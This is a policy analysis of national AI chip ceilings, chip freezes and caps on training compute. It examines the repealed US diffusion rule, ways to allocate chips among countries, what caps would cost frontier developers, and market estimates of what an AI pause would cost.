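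Each middle-tier country could install chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

- 790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

CSIS puts the cost of that many chips at about $1.25 billion. The ceiling covered the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 for more. A country could double its ceiling by signing an agreement with Washington on protecting the technology.

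There were also three ways to bring in chips without using up the national allowance:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer outside the bottom tier | About 1,700 H100s a year per buyer |
| National approval | Companies from any tier but the bottom one | In each country, a ceiling per company that rose in steps from about 100,000 H100s in late 2025 to 270,000 a year later and 320,000 in 2027 |
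| Universal approval | Companies from the top tier | 7 percent of the company's own AI computing in any one middle-tier country, and 25 percent outside the top tier altogether |

American companies with universal approval also had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States.

These routes could bring in far more chips than the ceiling allows. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 7 percent of that is 350,000, seven times a middle-tier country's allowance. Thirty buyers using the small-order route could together import more in one year than the ceiling permitted in three. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, warn that one company could do the same through shell companies, and suggest cutting the small-order limit to about 300 chips.

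The ceiling mainly restricted who could own chips in a country, and had much less effect on how many chips the country could host. It would hardly have affected a government content to rent from Microsoft or Google, but a government that wanted a national champion would have had to get that company through American security vetting, which required a plan to limit Chinese equipment in its data centres.

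The Bureau wanted middle-tier countries to be able to train any model short of the frontier. It set the limits for nationally approved companies about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Even the basic ceiling of 49,900 H100s allowed large training runs. If one owner had held all of those chips, it could have reached 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days and 10^26 in about 23 days.

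A ceiling of 50,000 H100s or their equivalent would have limited a country to a shrinking share of world computing capacity as other countries added chips. The allowance was 0.4 percent of world capacity in mid-2025 and 0.16 percent a year later, and it would be 0.06 percent in mid-2027 if sales kept growing at their recent pace. CSIS argues that the ceiling would have tightened because 50,000 H100s convert to only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, which is misleading because the 13,000 chips do as much computing as the 50,000. Under a worldwide freeze, the country's share wouldn't shrink this way, because everyone else would stop growing too.

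### Who objected, and how much they stood to lose

Allies in the middle tier objected to being ranked there as much as to the chip limits. Seventeen EU members were in that tier, including Poland and the Baltic states, which CSIS expected to feel bitterly slighted after years of backing American security policy. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that the tiers split the EU's internal market. India and Israel complained too, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who think India was the main partner likely to reach its limit quickly.

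Nvidia called the rule misguided and a threat to innovation and growth worldwide. Nvidia's own losses are hard to establish because chips were scarce, so a chip that Malaysia could not buy would probably have gone to someone else. CSIS expected projects to move to top-tier countries, above all Australia.

Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably put it over the 7 percent limit. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent. That can't be right, because the rule set no ceiling in the United States or the top-tier allied countries, which by CSIS's account already had more than 75 percent of AI data-centre capacity.

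There seems to be no published estimate of what the rule would have cost in total. The Bureau's own analysis covers only paperwork: 800 extra submissions, at up to an hour and a half each, or at most 1,200 hours. CSIS lists the projects at risk but doesn't price the damage:

- Malaysia expected about 3.5 gigawatts of data centres by 2027, nearly half of it built for the newest AI chips.
- India had about 3 gigawatts planned, and the industrialist Mukesh Ambani had announced a separate campus of the same size for $20 billion to $30 billion.
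- A Brazilian developer proposed a 4.75-gigawatt "AI City" costing more than $90 billion.

Malaysia's announced AI projects alone would have held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, assuming one kilowatt each, or 34 times the country's ceiling. Approved American companies could have filled some of that capacity, but ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there and could not have won approval. Many of the announced projects would never have been built anyway, so these figures overstate the rule's cost.

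The best defence of the rule is that few buyers needed more than it allowed. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell under the small-order limit, especially those from universities and hospitals. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy agree that 50,000 H100s would cover much of the commercial use in most countries. The Bureau justified the ceilings by arguing that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries, and that a limit on each country would leave fewer chips to divert. Controlling only a few suspect countries had tended to move the smuggling elsewhere. Some countries in the Middle East and Central Asia would have gained from the rule, because they had needed a licence for every chip and it would have let them place small orders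 without one.

CSIS responds to the argument about need by saying that even a country unlikely to build a leading AI industry resents being forbidden to try. Such countries object to being permanently ranked below others, so a higher limit would not have resolved their objection.

### Repeal, and bargaining country by country

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status". CSIS had thought it more likely than not that Trump would keep and expand the rule.

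The formal repeal took another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General in November 2025 to decide the legal status of the announcement, which was only a press release. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. On November 19, 2026, a new rule removed most of the old one but added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

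The ceiling therefore never blocked a sale, so it provides no evidence of what national ceilings cost in practice. It is still good evidence of how governments and companies react to them.

Separate deals replaced the ceilings. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates agreed on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large as their own. Each year's reported 500,000 chips would be about 23 times the old ceiling. In November 2025 Washington authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300s each to Humain and to G42, an Emirati company. By CSIS's conversion, each licence covered more than two and a half times the computing power that the rule would have let a whole country install.

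Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had doubted that the government could negotiate dozens of such deals well, because the one between Microsoft and G42 had taken months. Bargaining also favours countries with something to offer, such as the Emirates with their money and cheap energy, over poorer countries that need chips just as much.

### Three ways to divide a frozen stock

A worldwide freeze would need a rule for national shares, even if the rule is only that every country keeps what it has. India is a useful example of a middle-income country. Its government has secured about 38,000 chips, but there is no reliable public count of those in private hands. The table below divides 31 million H100-equivalents using United Nations population estimates for 2025 and International Monetary Fund figures for 2025 GDP at market exchange rates.

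| | Existing holdings | Shares by GDP | Shares by population |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 million | 8.1 million | 1.3 million |
| China | 3 million | 5.1 million | 5.3 million |
| European Union | Under 6 million | 5.6 million | 1.7 million |
| India | 38,000 public chips, plus private ones | 1.1 million | 5.5 million |
| United Arab Emirates | No public count | 150,000 | 43,000 |

India's share of a chip limit allocated by GDP would be about 29 times the number of chips its government has secured, and its share by population would be about 145 times that number. Even if private owners hold nine times as many chips as the government has secured, India could nearly triple its total stock under the GDP rule. Adjusting GDP for local prices would raise India's part of the world economy from 3.5 to about 8.5 percent and its share of the limit to 2.6 million chips.

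If the shares are tradable permits to run chips, nobody has to ship hardware, because an American company with too few permits can rent some from India. At an elasticity of 1, one year into the freeze, the scarcity rent on an H100-equivalent is $2.25 an hour, or about $20,000 a year. At that rent, having a GDP share rather than keeping only its 38,000 chips would be worth about $21 billion a year to India, or half a percent of its GDP. A population share would be worth about $109 billion. The United States would pay around $280 billion a year under the GDP rule and $420 billion under the population rule.

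India would have good reason to resist a freeze at existing holdings. For as long as the freeze lasted, India would have to pay scarcity prices to the countries that bought early, and its own plans would stop at a fraction of a percent of the world's stock. China could object that American export controls have kept its holdings down, and that a freeze would make their effect permanent. The history of the US rule suggests that countries would resent being ranked as much as they would resent the cost.

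The United States is the large holder expected to resist the GDP and population rules. China, the second-largest holder, gains about 2 million H100-equivalents under either. Europe probably gains under the GDP rule but could well lose under the population rule. The Emirates do badly under all three rules, because one year of their planned imports is nearly eight times their GDP share. A rich latecomer with ambitious plans would therefore prefer no limit, and it could not count on support from other latecomers.

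National limits are harder to apply when foreign companies own the chips. If an American company's chips in Mumbai count toward India's share, India can use up its share without controlling any chips. If they count toward the American share, the company has a reason to leave the United States. The US rule mostly avoided the problem by leaving approved companies' chips out of the national totals.

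One compromise would let current owners keep their chips but give latecomers part of the right to make replacements. Reserving a tenth of replacements for latecomers would eventually shift about 3 million H100-equivalents to them. They would have to wait, though, because few chips will need replacing before 2029.

### What a training cap leaves open

Under the example training cap, India could buy as many chips as it could afford. Its 38,000 public chips, if they were all as fast as H100s and worked together, would reach the 10^25 limit in about three days. A training run at the limit costs roughly $22 million in computing, under 2 percent of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. All other uses would still be allowed, including public services, research and serving foreign models from Indian data centres.

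The best-documented national models are all under the cap. At six operations per token for each parameter in use, the main stage of training took roughly:

- Apertus, from Switzerland's public universities (2025): 6 × 70×10^9 × 15×10^12 ≈ 6.3×10^24 FLOP
- Falcon 180B, from a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi (2023): 6 × 180×10^9 × 3.5×10^12 ≈ 3.8×10^24 FLOP
- A.X K1, built by SK Telecom for South Korea's national model programme (2025): 6 × 33×10^9 × 10×10^12 ≈ 2×10^24 FLOP

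A.X K1 has the smallest training compute of the three because it uses only about 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for each token. Apertus is the closest to the limit, at nearly two thirds of it, so a successor twice as large would exceed it. All three would be illegal under the 10^24 limit of Scher and colleagues.

The cap would hurt countries that hope to compete at the frontier. South Korea wants its national model to reach 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Models already above the cap could stay in service, so South Korea would be competing against larger models than it could legally train. Mistral, a private French company and Europe's best-known developer, trained Mistral Large 2 with about 2×10^25 FLOP, twice the limit, according to Epoch AI.

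The European gigafactories would lose part of their purpose, because the European Commission justifies them largely by the need to train very large models. A site with 100,000 B200s could reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve hours. It could still run experiments, train smaller models and serve users, but the same chips spread over several ordinary data centres could do those things just as well.

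## What a training cap costs directly

Estimating the cost of a training cap starts with counting who would exceed it. Far more would exceed the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, than the loosest, 10^27 FLOP.

### Who exceeds each threshold

The computing costs in the table scale up or down from the earlier estimate of $22 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

| Cap | Computing cost of one run at the limit | Models known to be above it | Forecast without a cap |
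|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | $2.2 billion | None confirmed | The first may come in 2027 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $220 million | The first was Grok-3, in February 2025 | About 30 by the start of 2027; 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $22 million | More than 30 by June 2025 | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $2.2 million | 50 to 100 by mid-2025 | No published forecast found |

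The count of models above 10^25 comes from Epoch AI. Its researchers examined the best-known developers directly, then searched public leaderboards for other models that scored as well as the weakest model known to exceed that threshold. This search becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because a good score no longer implies a large training run. DeepSeek-V3 outscores the original GPT-4 with about a seventh of the compute.

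At least seven developers had passed 10^25 by then: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, xAI and the American start-up Inflection. Anthropic is almost certainly an eighth. A cap of 10^24 would also affect DeepSeek, Switzerland's public universities, SK Telecom, the Abu Dhabi institute behind Falcon, EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute, bringing the total to fourteen. Both counts are minimums because they include only developers with well-documented runs.

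Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. The researchers first projected each year's largest training run from the money spent on its hardware, the price of computing and the length of the run. They then assumed that other models would be distributed below the largest one as they have been since 2010. Their median forecast for the start of 2030 is 235 models, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. The scenarios differ mostly in spending, with the largest cluster costing $30 billion in the conservative scenario and $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

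The forecasts for the end of 2028 are 90 percent ranges from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). If the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grows steadily between Epoch AI's figures for 2027 and 2030, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range of 45 to 148. This agreement is weak evidence that either forecast is right, because both extrapolate from largely the same history.

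These forecasts understate the number of training runs that a regulator would have to consider. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, but a cap that covers later training stages would apply to both. Epoch AI's list also omits many models well below the frontier. Of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, Epoch AI considered only 156 notable enough to include.

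Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, which comes to a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. This threshold works for reporting duties but not for a ban, because once nobody may train a larger model, the largest run stops growing and the threshold stops moving.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026) adds in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold are therefore probably too high as well if they extrapolate from such estimates.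 For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's conservative scenario of about 10 models by 2027 now looks more plausible than its median scenario. But this evidence comes from one company, and others may train larger models to reach the same quality.

The disclosure weakens the claim that a high cap is expensive. If a cap of 10^26 had been in force since January, Anthropic could still have trained most of its 2026 models, in a year when its quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $17 billion.

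The case for a high cap, such as 10^26 FLOP, is weaker if models that advanced the frontier needed less compute than that, because the cap would not have prevented them. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which a cap on FLOP doesn't limit, although he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes later training stages, so the company has not lowered the figure just by moving compute to those stages. The word "most" still allows exceptions. The commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's strongest public models, the Fable series, took more than 10^26, perhaps 3×10^26, and that a larger run planned for 2027 will take about 1.5×10^27. If these guesses are right, a cap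 of 10^26 would already constrain Anthropic's strongest models, and a cap of 10^27 would begin to do so in 2027.

Nesov also thinks some of the smaller Claude models may have learned from a larger one. Under Aguirre's wide count, those models could be over 10^26 as well.

### Where the freed chips go

If the shares from the inventory apply, a developer with a million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, would use 70 percent of its compute for R&D and a tenth of that R&D compute for final training runs.

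- final training runs: 70,000
- experiments, data generation and other R&D: 630,000
- serving customers: 300,000

If the cap forbade every final run and the developer gave all 70,000 chips to its customers, the capacity available to them would rise by 23 percent. At an elasticity of 1, the price needed to fill that capacity would be 19 percent lower. If the developer instead divided the chips among its other uses in proportion to their size, customers would get about 22,600 of them, and the price would fall by about 7 percent. If it used all the chips for research, customers would gain nothing.

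Competition makes the first figure too optimistic, because customers can move between AI services and chips can be sublet, which spreads the benefit beyond the developer's own users. The five frontier developers would together free about 430,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to the other uses of the 16 million running at the end of 2025 would lower chip rents by just under 3 percent. That gain equals about ten days' growth in the world's AI capacity, which grew 2.6-fold in a year. The gain would be larger if developers' share of world compute rose as Epoch AI calculates. If OpenAI and Anthropic alone held 80 percent, 7 percent of their chips would be 5.6 percent of the world's.

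The developer would probably use most of the freed chips for research. Under the cap, it could legally improve its models only through better methods and better data, so experiments that find them would become more valuable. It would also train more models just below the limit, for instance one for programming and one for medicine instead of the single large model it had planned for both.

Customers would gain more from a limit on research than from a training cap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI by making companies move compute away from work on new capabilities. In their example, that work falls from 66 to 20 percent of a company's compute, and serving customers takes 51 percent. The 46 percent moved is more than six times the 7 percent that the training cap frees. Their proposal also requires the company to log what every chip is doing,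 which the example training cap doesn't.

Better data on these shares may be on the way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three things the company wants frontier developers to measure publicly. For now, even the figures for Anthropic depend on what one counts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn 2026) reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for R&D in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion for serving customers. That puts R&D at 80 percent of the combined total and would raise the freed share from 7 to 8 percent.

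### What the developer loses

At $1.50 an hour each, the 430,000 freed H100-equivalents cost about $5.7 billion a year. The five developers together lose $1.1 billion a year if the chips' next best use is worth 80% of that, and the full $5.7 billion if the chips stand idle.

Chip rent is a poor measure of what a final run is worth, because the other nine tenths of R&D spending partly lead up to that run. Some of this work keeps its value under a cap, since a cleaner data set or a faster training method also improves a smaller model. Other work loses its purpose, such as preparing a cluster for a run ten times the size of the last one. Counting only final runs therefore gives a lower bound on the cap's direct cost, and counting all R&D, which is 70 percent of the developer's compute, gives an upper bound that is certainly too high.

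#### A smaller lead over followers

Under the example training cap, any company with $22 million to spend on computing can train a model as large as the law allows. A frontier developer keeps its data, staff and capacity for experiments, but it can no longer outspend followers on the training run.

Anthropic's results suggest that customers respond quickly to the relative quality of models. Its revenue rose about 150 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes part of the slowdown to a period when its models lost ground to OpenAI's. He also mentions complaints about how long the company keeps Fable users' data and a possible seasonal dip in use, so model quality does not explain all of the slowdown. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay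 by use, and Kahn notes that many of them can leave with little or no notice.

For the first few years, the example training cap would protect the leaders, because their old models stay in service while no newcomer may train one as large. A follower with 10^25 FLOP needs methods ten times as efficient to match an old model that took 10^26. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and a tenfold gain takes a little over three and a half years. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 triple efficiency. If efficiency tripled every year,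 a tenfold gain would take about two years.

The protection is imperfect because the old models become outdated. Without further training, any information they use about later events has to be looked up, and their makers can't remove faults users discover.

The customer losses that each developer fears also overstate the cost to developers as a group. Much of the return on a big training run comes from taking customers from rivals, and those gains and losses cancel when a cap stops every developer at once. This is presumably why Anthropic, in Mowshowitz's reading, would slow down only if the whole industry did. If a cap exempted some countries, these losses would no longer cancel, and the companies under the cap would bear them in full.

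#### Lower prices

If followers catch up, prices fall. Kahn reports that Anthropic's filing lists forced cuts in token prices as a risk. The company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. A 10 percent price cut that brought in no extra use would have added $1.7 billion to that loss, quadrupling it.

That $1.7 billion would have gone to customers. An analyst estimating the cap's cost to society should leave such price cuts out of the total, or count them as both a loss to developers and an equal gain to users. They belong in an estimate of how hard developers would fight the cap. Society does lose the better models that the forbidden runs would have produced, but that loss needs a separate estimate, which is much harder to make.

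#### Contracts for computing

Frontier developers sign for computing capacity years before they need it. The November 10 amendment to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share offering, lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule:

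- $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026
- a further $381 billion by the end of 2030
- nearly all the rest, about $449 billion, from 2031 to 2045

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that at least $276.2 billion of this will go to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the three companies deliver, so it would pay nothing for a data centre that never opens. Anthropic's own customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future purchases by June 2026, according to Kahn.

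Losing final runs alone would barely affect the mismatch. At 7 percent of $70.7 billion, final runs account for $4.9 billion a year. If Anthropic sublet that capacity at rents 3 percent lower, it would lose about $130 million. It might not need to sublet. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, traces the third-quarter loss to expensive short-term rentals. At 7 percent of that quarter's compute spending, final runs would have taken about $700 million, a seventh of those rentals, so Anthropic could shed the unused capacity by letting some of them expire.

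Some of the long contracts can also be ended early. The investment site inter.capital reports that Anthropic's first SpaceX contract, which runs until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, lets either side leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since signed more deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion in total by Forlini's account, and these may not have the same clause.

The contracts become dangerous for developers if the cap makes much of their other R&D pointless. If half the R&D chips at all five developers became surplus, that would be 35 percent of their compute, or 2.1 million H100-equivalents, and releasing it onto the rental market would lower rents by about 13 percent. Anthropic would lose about $3.3 billion a year on the roughly $25 billion a year of capacity it would be trying to sublet. Most of that loss would again be a transfer, this time to whoever rented the cheaper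 chips.

Slower growth would hurt Anthropic more than idle chips would. Its computing obligations average about $117 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030, while its revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year, so revenue has to grow by about 70 percent to cover them. The company can easily pay for the next year, since Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans its commitments around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile. If a cap kept growth below even that forecast, the company would be in difficulty in about 2028, and the cloud companies that had built data centres for it would share the loss.

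### Why a lower cap costs more

Lowering the cap from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP covers the companies with the next-largest training runs, and it also changes what the rule has to count and who else it affects. Below some point, a limit on FLOP no longer works without limits on research.

#### Later training and small users

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, the long first stage of training took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now depend much more on later stages, such as reinforcement learning, and on data that other models write. If a cap ignored those stages, developers would have reason to use the freed chips for them. Counting them prevents this but makes the cap more restrictive than it looks. If a developer uses as much compute for later training as for the first stage, the example training cap allows only 5×10^24 FLOP for each.

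Counting later stages of training also applies the cap to users who have never trained a model from scratch. Many companies adapt a free model to their own data, which needs very little compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train. A hospital that adapted it to its own records would exceed the example training cap at the first step, because the earlier training counts. It could use the smaller Llama 3.1 70B instead, which took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP and leaves room for adaptation under the example cap, but that model would exceed a cap of 10^24.

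A training cap also burdens ordinary firms that further train existing models, although the usual claim is that it burdens only a few developers. The plan by Scher and colleagues allows 10^23 FLOP of further training, enough to train Llama 3.1 70B on about 240 billion tokens, far more than a hospital's records contain. Adding the same allowance to the example training cap would noticeably reduce its cost to ordinary firms, with little downside.

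#### More developers, and universities among them

A training run of 10^25 FLOP is a project for a company or a country. At 10^24 FLOP, the computing costs $2.2 million, which a large university grant can cover, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s finishes the run in a little over a day. The largest biology models and the cheap general models that many businesses run themselves fall between these two thresholds. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone may download, about 5×10^24. Under the agreement they propose, both models would stay in use, but nobody could train a successor on the same scale.

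The lower limit also affects more of a frontier developer's research. Few experiments cost $220 million, but many cost $2.2 million, so the 7 percent figure for affected chips no longer holds at 10^24. Scher and colleagues require approval for much smaller runs, which would add monitoring costs.

#### Bans on research

A fixed FLOP limit allows better models every year, because better methods get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their limit to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. They therefore add a ban on research that advances towards superintelligence (AI much better than people at every mental task) or would make the agreement harder to verify. They describe the ban as narrow and would check compliance through methods including interviews and whistleblowers.

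A limit on computing can't stop much algorithmic research. Barnett's paper on algorithmic innovation catalogued 36 improvements in the first stage of training. Half of them would have been possible under a limit set at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or under a limit of eight H100s. The experiments by Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, which takes under three hours on a single H100 and would go unnoticed by data-centre inspectors.

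A ban on better training methods could be the most expensive part of a low cap. It could cover much of the 63 percent of a frontier developer's compute that goes to R&D other than final training runs, though not all, since some of that compute goes to safety testing and product development. University research on new algorithms would stop too.

Such a ban may be hard to keep narrow. Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than three times as much to progress as better model designs. Their models were small and they measured only the first stage of training, but if the pattern holds for large models, a ban limited to designs would leave most of the progress untouched. Extending it to data would restrict much more ordinary work, since many businesses collect and clean text for their own purposes. Banning efficiency research would also affect customers, because the work that lets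 a developer train a better model within the limit often makes models cheaper to run, and customers would lose those savings.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they don't estimate how much. They argue that even a 10 percent risk of extinction would justify these losses. An exact figure for the cost of the research ban matters mainly to readers who think the risk is much lower, and nobody seems to have published one.

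A limit on results could avoid the research ban. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better methods would then let a developer reach the limit with less computing power but not pass it, so there would be less reason to ban them. Kaplan is open to the idea, but he warns that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could stop at the agreed loss and use its freed chips for the later stages of training. Outsiders would also need access to the model to measure its loss, whereas they can estimate a FLOP total from the number of chips and the length of the run.

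## What slower AI progress costs

A limit on computing can delay better models, so everyone who would have used them loses some benefit. This is usually the largest cost of a limit and always the least certain, because nobody knows how good the delayed models would have been or what people would have done with them. Plausible estimates of what a one-year delay would cost the United States range from about $200 billion to more than $100 trillion.

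An analyst should report the cost of delay separately from the direct costs. Market data are enough to price idle chips and higher rents, but the cost of delay depends on a forecast of economic growth. A single total would obscure the more reliable estimate. Most supporters of a limit also want the delay, since it gives them time for safety work, so the analyst should report its cost alongside that benefit.

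### How long the delay would be

At the rates of improvement estimated earlier, it would take about two to three and a half years for new models under the example training cap to match an old model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Until then, new models would bring little progress at the frontier, so the cap would delay better models about as much as a complete pause, although it directly affects only about 7 percent of a developer's chips. Matching a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models were, would take less time.

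The example chip freeze delays models more gradually. A developer that spends 7 percent of its chips on final runs could make those runs five times larger by taking another 28 percent from experiments, enough for about a year of growth at the recent pace. But it would lose the better methods those experiments might have produced.

Neither limit stops people from making better use of existing models. Companies could still build software around them, reorganise work to suit them and make them cheaper to run.

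### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

In May 2026, the investor Peter McCluskey estimated how an AI pause would affect share prices, because he wanted to protect his own AI shares and predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In his scenario, an international agency restricts all data centres above a threshold for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their normal speed. The rules allow inference, which grows because computing gets cheaper. After the pause, moderate regulation holds progress to half of what it would have been.

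| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate loss | Loss after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | $4.5 trillion (56%) | $4.0 trillion (50%) |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | $7.5 trillion (34%) | $5.2 trillion (24%) |
| Frontier developers | $3 trillion | $2.1 trillion (69%) | $1.9 trillion (64%) |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | $1.7 trillion (44%) | $1.4 trillion (34%) |
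| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | $4.2 trillion (12%) | $0.2 trillion (1%) |
| Total | $72 trillion | $20 trillion (27.8%) | $12.7 trillion (17.6%) |

Frontier developers lose the largest share of their value but account for only a tenth of the total loss. Chipmakers lose more than twice as much in dollars, and hyperscalers more than three times as much. If the model is roughly right, a strict limit on training would also cost companies other than the few frontier developers. The table understates the developers' share of the loss because McCluskey counts Google and Meta, which train frontier models, as hyperscalers. He also includes the developers in his S&P 500 total, although OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly listed when he wrote. Without the developers, the index falls 26 percent.

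Some of the immediate losses come from a brief overreaction, as frightened investors sell and lenders demand repayment. The rest of the S&P 500 recovers almost completely within a year.

The estimated loss to chipmakers depends heavily on the assumed 90 percent cut in training spending. If "training" covers all R&D compute, such a cut at the five frontier developers would free up roughly a fifth of the AI chips running at the end of 2025. The example training cap would directly free up about 3 percent. McCluskey's figures therefore fit a pause on most frontier research better than they fit the example cap.

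### What drives his result

McCluskey varied six assumptions one at a time. Each cell gives the immediate fall in the S&P 500, then the fall in hyperscalers' shares.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to growth (0.4, 0.7, 0.95) | 22.5%, 26.8% | 27.8%, 34.1% | 31.8%, 40.4% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new frontier training (0.25, 0.5, 0.8) | 22.2%, 26.3% | 27.8%, 34.1% | 31.2%, 38.9% |
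| Strictness after the pause (progress at 75%, 50%, 30% of normal) | 24.5%, 29.5% | 27.8%, 34.1% | 30.3%, 37.7% |
| Yearly growth in compute (40%; 63% slowing to 40%; 80%) | 24.1%, 29.0% | 27.8%, 34.1% | 30.8%, 38.4% |
| Length of the pause (1, 2, 4 years) | 27.5%, 33.7% | 27.8%, 34.1% | 29.6%, 36.7% |
| Easy tasks still left to automate | 27.1%, 33.2% | 27.8%, 34.1% | 28.4%, 34.9% |

He also varied the first two together, with these falls in the S&P 500:

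| | Training matters little | Medium | Training matters a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is one technology among several | 18.9% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| AI dominates growth | 24.6% | 31.8% | 35.9% |

The length of the pause hardly affects the model's cost estimate, because more than 99 percent of the forecast shortfall in AI revenue comes after the pause ends, when regulation keeps progress at half speed. The shortfall is $1.8 trillion in 2028 and 2029 combined, and about $541 trillion from 2030 to 2040. The model therefore mostly measures the cost of a lasting slowdown.

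Its program also prints an "implied" loss in AI companies' value of $840 trillion, more than eleven times the combined value of all the companies in the model. The sector losses presumably depend on a later step that scales this figure down, and an analyst should check that step before relying on the sector losses.

None of the tables varies the most important assumption, that without a pause economic growth would rise gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040. AI revenue would then reach $200 trillion a year, well above the roughly $117 trillion the whole world produced in 2025. McCluskey presents this more as what markets would believe in 2028 than as his own forecast. In 2021 Tom Davidson, a researcher who takes the possibility of such growth seriously, tentatively estimated a 30 percent chance that it would occur over some ten-year period before 2100.

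Bond yields provide another test of McCluskey's forecast. He expects interest rates of about 11 percent in 2029 without regulation, and 7 percent with a pause. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports a yield of 5.38 percent on 30-year US government bonds on September 14, 2026. Investors who expected 11 percent rates within three years would be unlikely to lend for 30 years at 5.38 percent. However, McCluskey predicts that AI's power will surprise markets, mainly in 2027. If it doesn't, share prices will reflect much less expected AI growth, so a pause would lower them less.

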